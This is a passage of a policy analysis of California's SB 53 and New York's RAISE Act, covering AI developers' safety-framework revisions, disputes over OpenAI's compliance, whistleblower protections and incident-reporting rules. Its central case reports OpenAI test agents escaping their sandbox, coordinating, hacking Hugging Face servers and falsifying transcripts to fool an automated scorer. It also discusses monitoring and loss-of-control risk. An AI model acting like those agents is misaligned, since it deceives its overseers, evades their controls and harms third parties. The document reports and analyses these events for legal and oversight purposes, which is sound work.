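|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, June 2026 version | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

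Excluding new commitments, 75 percent of the material changes across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or moved a commitment. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind's revisions illustrate the concern about vague promises. The company had set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later deleted the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

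The new law does not seem to have made companies more forthcoming. The strict score was 60 percent for revisions before 2026 and 67 percent afterwards, but there are too few revisions to show a trend. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision by explaining its general purpose without listing which commitments it changed. Publishing a marked-up comparison of the two versions would solve most of this problem with almost no effort.

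xAI's revision is a more straightforward problem. If the June document is the framework that xAI relies on under SB 53, a revision with 44 material changes and no published explanation is hard to square with the duty to publish a justification. Zhu's definition of "material" applies to single commitments, though, and the law's applies to the framework as a whole, so the count does not prove a violation.

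The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, did the first classification and the repeat checks, and Zhu, who had designed the study, settled the disputed cases. No second person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less closely about which ones a company had announced. On a sample of the changes, their classifications gave strict scores of 52 and 55 percent, compared with 58 percent for Zhu's, so the main finding does not depend on how a few borderline changes were classified.

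### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most changes of any revision in the table. In February 2026, it dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher considers that the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant a ruinous delay while competitors carried on. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

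Kaplan's reason is familiar and would support a common rule for all developers. Karnofsky's is harder to reconcile with SB 53. If a strict voluntary policy tempts a company to underestimate how dangerous its models are, a legally binding one should tempt it more, because the company both measures the danger and bears the consequences of finding it.

SB 53 did little to stop Anthropic from changing its old Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had chosen a separate framework to comply with the law, so it had no legal duty to follow the policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. Anthropic had told California legislators that companies might cut back on disclosure if it remained voluntary, yet it left its own more detailed policy voluntary. Even if the old policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could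 have dropped the pause commitment by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments, but it did not publish a marked-up comparison, though it has done so for five other revisions. Zhu gives examples of the 27 changes that Anthropic left out of its explanation. Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it had moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework. Anthropic publishes a list of changes to that framework, covering four versions up to July 2026, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them.

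### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests, and although OpenAI had no definitive proof that it had this capability, the company could not rule it out.

At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke both its own framework and the law.

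OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the framework's column on the risks of such models, but the neighboring column of required safeguards contains no such condition. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify what it meant.

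Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that it did not look ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The plain text favors their reading. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since misalignment safeguards make most sense for a model that can act alone, and there was a little doubt even before the dispute. In April 2025 an outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the safeguards.

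Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on its own experts' judgment and on indirect tests, and acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but did not make the same assumption about long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well either.

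A state official would have to settle several points in order:

1. The Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February 2026. The Midas Project assumed this, and OpenAI did not dispute it in its reply to Nolan.
2. The model's High rating triggered the misalignment safeguards, either on its own or because the model also had long-range autonomy.
3. OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale. It monitored "all internal Codex usage", which suggests wide use but does not give the number of users.
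4. The safeguards were missing or too weak. OpenAI came close to conceding this, because it wrote that its monitoring, which did not work in real time, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

If all four hold, OpenAI broke the law even if it honestly misread its own rules. Good faith would help it defend only its public statements that it had complied.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the dispute is known. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place.

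### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had published no risk tiers under the newer Frontier Governance Framework for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections for the framework's four risk categories (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control).

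The allegation combines a promise by OpenAI with a rule in the statute. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and documents the results in what California calls transparency reports. SB 53 requires those reports to summarize the risk assessments a company carries out under its framework, along with their results.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship between the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one in May.

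That is a fairly good answer for cyberattacks. The new framework's definition of the third cyber tier is almost word for word the old framework's 2025 definition of "Critical". Anyone who knows both documents can work out Astra's tier, although a reader of the system card should not have to. The second and third tiers for biological and chemical weapons also match levels in the old framework. Harmful manipulation is a weak basis for a complaint, because OpenAI wrote that its approach to it was still exploratory and that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

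The serious gap is in the treatment of loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has a category for models that speed up AI research, but no general rating for whether people can still direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as largely "exploratory", and it could argue that assigning one to Astra was not yet practicable. But in the same document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, it should have summarized it in the transparency report. If it did not, it needs to explain why.

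OpenAI did describe its precautions in a statement on Astra's cyber capabilities. It said that it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing, and could interrupt dangerous activity. These precautions help guard against a model escaping human control, and they look stronger than the monitoring OpenAI described in February. But the public and the state cannot learn from them how likely OpenAI thought such an escape was.

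The allegation remains unresolved, and OpenAI's wording gives it a better defense than it had in February. The Preparedness Framework contained an unqualified requirement that the company had to explain away. The document it wrote after SB 53 took effect includes qualifications such as "where appropriate and practicable", so an official would have to show that publishing a tier was practicable before showing that OpenAI had failed to do it.

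## Filing in confidence: summaries of internal use and reports by employees

Developers must publish a transparency report only for models they deploy, so a company can use a new model in its own research and programming for months without publishing anything about it. Unless the model causes a reportable incident, a state can learn about it only from a confidential summary from the developer or from an employee who reports a danger.

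Staff at frontier developers often use stronger models than any customer can buy. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had built an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company publishes such reports every three to six months, but SB 53 does not require them, and another developer could keep a similar model secret.

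*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies may also run their internal models with fewer safeguards. One of the models behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was unreleased, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research. A model may then help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows the first model exists.

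### The internal-use summary

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, but not other frontier developers, to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The law does not define "reasonable" or expressly allow Cal OES to refuse a schedule. A developer could make a fair case for filing every six months. A yearly summary would be harder to defend, because a company might train, use and replace a model in that time.

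Developers file summaries through an online portal that also accepts incident reports. SB 53 requires an incident report to include four things, among them the date and a plain description of what happened, but it has no such list for a summary. Cal OES's web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the statutory sentence about summaries and adds no instructions on length or contents. A developer could probably meet the duty with a few paragraphs. They would have to be truthful, since the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to public statements.

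Large frontier developers will have to submit equivalent summaries to New York's DFS office once the RAISE Act takes effect. New York's summaries may be better, because the office could use its rulemaking power to specify what they must contain. SB 53 expressly authorizes Cal OES to write regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that could substitute for California's.

Almost nothing is publicly known about the filings made so far. A developer on the default schedule should have sent at least three summaries by the end of September 2026, but Cal OES's page does not list the number of filings or the companies that have filed. The public cannot request the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 will cover incidents and need not mention summaries, so it may not show whether every company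 filed.

At first it was unclear which developers had to file. In January 2026 only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue tests, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Anthropic had by then published a framework to comply with the law, which suggests that it considered itself covered. Cal OES had no register of covered developers to help it identify missing summaries.

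### A company that assesses less has less to report

The most serious weakness is that SB 53 requires a developer to summarize "any assessment" it makes but sets no minimum number or standard for assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards a company for skipping assessments or making them less rigorous.

Suppose one developer assesses its strongest internal model every month and finds that the model can sometimes evade monitoring. It must include that finding in its next summary. A competitor with an equally dangerous model does not assess it that quarter, so it has nothing to summarize. The official who receives their filings will worry more about the first developer, even though it is more careful.

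A developer's framework limits this problem somewhat, because a company that promises monthly assessments in its framework breaks the law if it stops making them. But OpenAI, for example, promised to cover internal use only "in some cases", and an official would struggle to prove that the promise applied in any particular quarter.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

A company can assess its models thoroughly and still leave important information out of its summary of the results. Anthropic's August risk report is the best-documented example, because an outside evaluator, METR, read both the public report and a longer private version. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and studies how much AI is speeding up AI research.

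In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

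The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it understated the matter, because readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2 or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

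METR had found gaps in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, too. That report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic had some reason for caution, because the speed-up is hard to measure. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, however, 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them. Given this uncertainty, a range would have been more useful to readers than a statement that the company was still below a twofold speed-up.

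METR could make the comparison only because Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers over about eleven weeks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

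Anthropic's filings with Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is more candid in them than in its public report. It could be, since competitors cannot read them. But SB 53 does not require a developer to attach the assessment it summarizes, and Cal OES has no private version to compare with the summary. A developer might also leave out faster AI research, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not list it. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control, all of which faster research could bring closer.

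### Minimum contents and regular reports

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot reduce its reporting by looking less closely. They would give a state agency limited power to write and update the rules, because which information is most useful will change with the technology. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports, so that a developer does not suffer for finding a problem early.

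A short list would help considerably. It could include the most capable model in general use inside the company, the date when most employees gained access to it, and the range of the company's estimates as well as the central figure. METR found the date of employee access especially useful at Anthropic because it let the evaluators place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The developer could provide all of these items without new research.

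The second proposal is regular reporting that does not depend on releases. Arnold and Llerena note METR's argument that assessments on a fixed schedule save time and remove the temptation to rush them before a launch. California already has such a schedule for its summaries, which is a strength of the law. Requiring the summaries to have minimum contents would therefore be a fairly small amendment, and it would do more good than shortening the three-month interval.

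### Which employees can report, and to whom

Employees can tell a state what a summary leaves out, if the law protects them from being punished for it. SB 53 most fully protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either one.

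A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or private evaluators. It also omits Cal OES, so the office that receives a company's summary may not receive an employee's warning about the same model.

Other employees rely on California's older whistleblower law. According to LawAI, that law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, and this now includes violations of SB 53. A programmer who knows that the company withheld a summary or filed a misleading one is therefore protected when telling the state. But if the company never promised to assess a model and did not assess it, there may be no violation to report, and neither law protects the programmer for warning that the model is dangerous.

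| Who makes the report | A danger that breaks no law | A violation of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, California | Protected if the danger results from a catastrophic risk | Protected |
| Other employee, California | Not protected | Protected |
| Contractor, California | Not protected | Not protected |
| Employee or contractor, New York | Protected if the danger to the public is substantial and specific | Protected |

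It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include most staff whose work relates to safety, or only the few who handle catastrophic risks. Information security staff have a good claim to be covered, because the whistleblower provisions treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage.

A lawsuit against xAI shows why an employee's job duties could matter under SB 53. Devin Kim, who led work on research tools there, alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was to present safety findings about its Grok chatbot to company leaders. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026), by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, reports that he sued in June 2026. SB 53 had not taken effect when he lost his job, but if the same thing happened today,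 a court would have to decide whether building research tools and repeatedly raising safety concerns made him "responsible" for addressing the risk.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send anyone who uses this channel a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice at work or writing to them once a year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considered the anonymous channel and the notices a step forward, despite wider misgivings about the law.

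Because of the channel, directors cannot easily claim ignorance of a danger that staff have reported. However, LawAI identified a gap between the good-faith belief an employee needs to use the channel and the "reasonable cause" they need to be protected from retaliation. An employee who sincerely reports a weakly supported worry may have no claim under SB 53 if their name leaks and the developer retaliates.

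In court, the burden of proof favors the employee. A covered employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also halt the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. LawAI rates the state's own penalty for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, less highly. That amount is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit.

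### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as all employees. The legislature removed protection for most of these people between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. The California Report had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. Contractors who test a model may see a dangerous ability before most of the staff do.

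Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft of the bill, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to predict a large enough disaster. The newspaper compared SB 53 with the laws for aviation, cars and railroads, which protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. It concluded that SB 53 generally protects people only after harm occurs.

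That conclusion goes too far. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk as foreseeable, so Senator Wiener was right to tell the newspaper that the protection applies before harm as well as after it. Rosenberg's objection is stronger. An employee must have reasonable cause to think that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. Few people could estimate that with confidence for a new kind of model, so a cautious employee may keep quiet.

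Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against developers, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Wiener called the law a "very bold new step" because it covers dangerous practices that may be legal.

Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports made to the government or within the company, not leaks to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Extending the same rules to contractors would have given the Attorney General more reports, some of them poor, but would not have entitled anyone to publish a company's secrets.

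New York's legislators relied on the state's existing labor law to protect whistleblowers, and that law gives workers broader protection than California's does. It covers contractors, and LawAI notes that it can apply to a serious danger to even one person. However, New York does not require an anonymous reporting channel. Its law will also help relatively few of the people who work on unreleased models, because so many frontier developers are based in California.

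### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers maintained that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an open letter to the company's leaders, they warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

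None of the three is publicly known to have made a claim under SB 53. As safety researchers, they would probably count as covered employees, and any warnings they gave their managers about a catastrophic risk could be protected. However, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) says Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. METR is a private organization, so SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to it, even though METR may understand the evidence better than any state office.

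If the researchers sued, they would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the information policies alone. Those policies could not lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting a protected concern to the Attorney General, but SB 53 leaves a company free to control what its staff tell an outside evaluator.

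## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, often while its engineers are still working out what happened. If it decides that the event does not qualify, it files no report, and the state may learn of the event from the news or not at all.

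### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists four kinds of event that qualify. For each kind, the last column of the table gives an invented example that falls short of it.

| What happens | What else the law requires | An event that falls short |
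|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury as a result | A foreign spy agency copies the weights and has not yet used them |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm on that scale: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A model attacks a bank by itself and does $200 million in damage |
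| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury as a result | A model escapes onto the internet and damages only computers |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | The model does this outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model lies to its supervisor in a test of whether it will lie |

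The first three kinds require actual harm. One injured person is enough if the cause is stolen weights or a loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk must, on the natural reading, reach the full statutory scale. Arnold and Llerena object that a government hardly needs a report of such a disaster, because everybody will already know about it. They would require developers to report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody is hurt. Their case is strongest for theft, because a state can do the most if it is warned before the thief uses the weights.

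Both laws count intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion threshold, though its value would be hard to agree on within days. The New York State Legislature also specified that a fall in a company's share price is not property damage, so a breach that wiped $5 billion off a developer's market value would not be catastrophic for that reason alone.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt, and it is the hardest to judge. Neither law defines "deceptive techniques" or specifies how large an increase in risk must be to count as material.

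### What a report contains and when it is due

A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The state could therefore receive only one paragraph, written when the developer knew least about the incident. New York may learn more, because its DFS office can write rules requiring further information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

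Members of the public can also report incidents. If someone else's model attacked a company, the company could report the attack directly to Cal OES but would have no duty to.

The deadlines depend on what the developer knows. New York's rule is codified in *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who must receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
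| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | Cal OES |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has | The DFS office |
| Either state, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

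New York's legislators had to negotiate for the stricter rule. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Suppose a developer establishes at 09:00 on 1 March 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred. It must report to New York by 09:00 on 4 March and to California by 16 March. If it discovers at the same time that people are in imminent physical danger, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority by 09:00 on 2 March. That alert does not replace New York's 72-hour report, and California's similar wording probably means its 15-day report is still required too.

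Now suppose the developer already had strong evidence at 09:00 on 26 February and spent three days confirming it. New York's deadline would run from 26 February, so the report would be due at 09:00 on 1 March, just as the developer reached its firm conclusion. California's deadline would still be 16 March if "discovering" an incident means establishing that it happened. New York's rule therefore removes much of the advantage of investigating slowly.

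Three of the four brief items require little understanding of the incident, so a developer should be able to complete them within three days, even after a complicated failure. The fourth, an explanation of why the incident qualifies, could take the company's lawyers and engineers weeks to settle if the incident is a suspected deception.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first serious test of the definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one exercise. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

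The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible exercises by mistake. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

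The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first public statement that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident.

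Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its network on 19 July, and its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

OpenAI's August account describes earlier signs. During development of its models, the agents sent their first unauthorized message on 12 May and first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared internal service, causing it to fail. OpenAI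 opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and resumed the tests. It said the leaders handling the failure had not known about the agents' messages or understood their significance.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. Their report, published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own, is the main independent evidence about the agents' behavior.

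OpenAI set narrow limits on the inquiry. The investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, concentrating on the last week. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

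Both states' reporting deadlines depend on what a developer knows, so an official judging whether OpenAI had reported on time would need evidence of what it knew and when. The outside investigators did not look for that evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

### Whether the intrusion met the definition

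The intrusion clearly does not fit the first three kinds of incident. It injured nobody, and no account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July for the Institute for Law & AI, therefore tested the intrusion against the fourth kind and found every element uncertain. The August reports strengthen the case that some elements are met.

The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, since they reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it, but that alone does not show that they deceived the company. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and that the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

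Wijk and colleagues later found that some had. At least 20 percent of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small. In every case they saw, the agent said it was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI added that its scorer did not perform the check the agents were trying to defeat.

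An official could reasonably call this deception "against the frontier developer". The scorer belonged to OpenAI, the wording does not require the deception to succeed, and a false transcript can mislead an employee as easily as a program. OpenAI could best reply that a scorer measures performance, and that cheating on a test, though dishonest, does not necessarily subvert the "controls or monitoring" that a developer uses to keep a model safe. The falsified transcripts make the official's argument stronger than it was in July, but a court could still reject it.

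The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. As Arnold and Llerena explain, ExploitGym was meant to draw out hacking skills on set exercises, not an attack on a real company. KQED also describes a test that fits the exclusion better. In April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed environment and send a message, and it succeeded. OpenAI had asked for nothing like that. Moreover, the agents sent their first unauthorized messages during a training run, not an evaluation.

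The remaining requirement is that the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The intrusion did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. They also point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so a loose reading would cover nearly everything.

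There is a respectable argument that the intrusion did show an increase in catastrophic risk. It was a small example of two dangers that the law counts as catastrophic on a larger scale, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and wrote that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would struggle to tell a state official that the event revealed nothing new about catastrophic risk. But the law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI could answer that the event revealed an existing danger, or that it had since deactivated the research model mainly responsible.

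On the evidence published by late August, the evaluation exclusion probably does not apply, the case for deception is fairly good, and the question of increased risk could be decided either way. A careful lawyer could have advised OpenAI not to file, though a careful official could have disagreed with that advice.

The uncertainty is a fault in the rule. Two technical reports and six days of outside investigation have only partly answered these questions, yet a developer must answer them before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because incident reports exist to provide those answers.

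### When the clock would have started

If the intrusion did qualify, OpenAI's reporting deadline would depend on when it discovered the incident. The table shows the deadline under each state's rules for four possible discovery dates in 2026. New York's act was not yet in force, so its column is hypothetical.

| Possible discovery | What OpenAI had learned | Due in California | Due under New York's rule |
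|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm about suspicious agent activity | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | A service failure that agents had caused | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside its network | 3 August | 22 July |
| 20 July | Its models' link to the Hugging Face attack | 4 August | 23 July |

The last date is the safest choice of discovery date for the Hugging Face attack, because the attack had not begun on 27 June or 5 July. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every deadline that would follow from discovery on 19 or 20 July. The earlier dates matter if the agents' escape within OpenAI's network was itself an incident. In that case, discovery on 27 June would have meant that New York's rule required a report more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

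SB 53 does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when one employee sees the evidence or when a manager understands it. Those moments can be weeks apart. According to OpenAI's account, a team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders responding in July did not know its significance. New York's wording is slightly clearer because it refers to facts the developer has learned rather than conclusions it has drawn, but it does not identify whose knowledge counts.

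A timely report might have added little to OpenAI's July statement, which contained far more than the four items the law requires. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that a report limited to those items would leave unanswered, including how hard the escape had been, how long OpenAI took to detect it, whether similar events had happened before, and when OpenAI planned to restart the tests. OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these in August, but a legal duty matters more for a developer that would otherwise disclose nothing.

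### Cal OES's answer and the legislators' doubts

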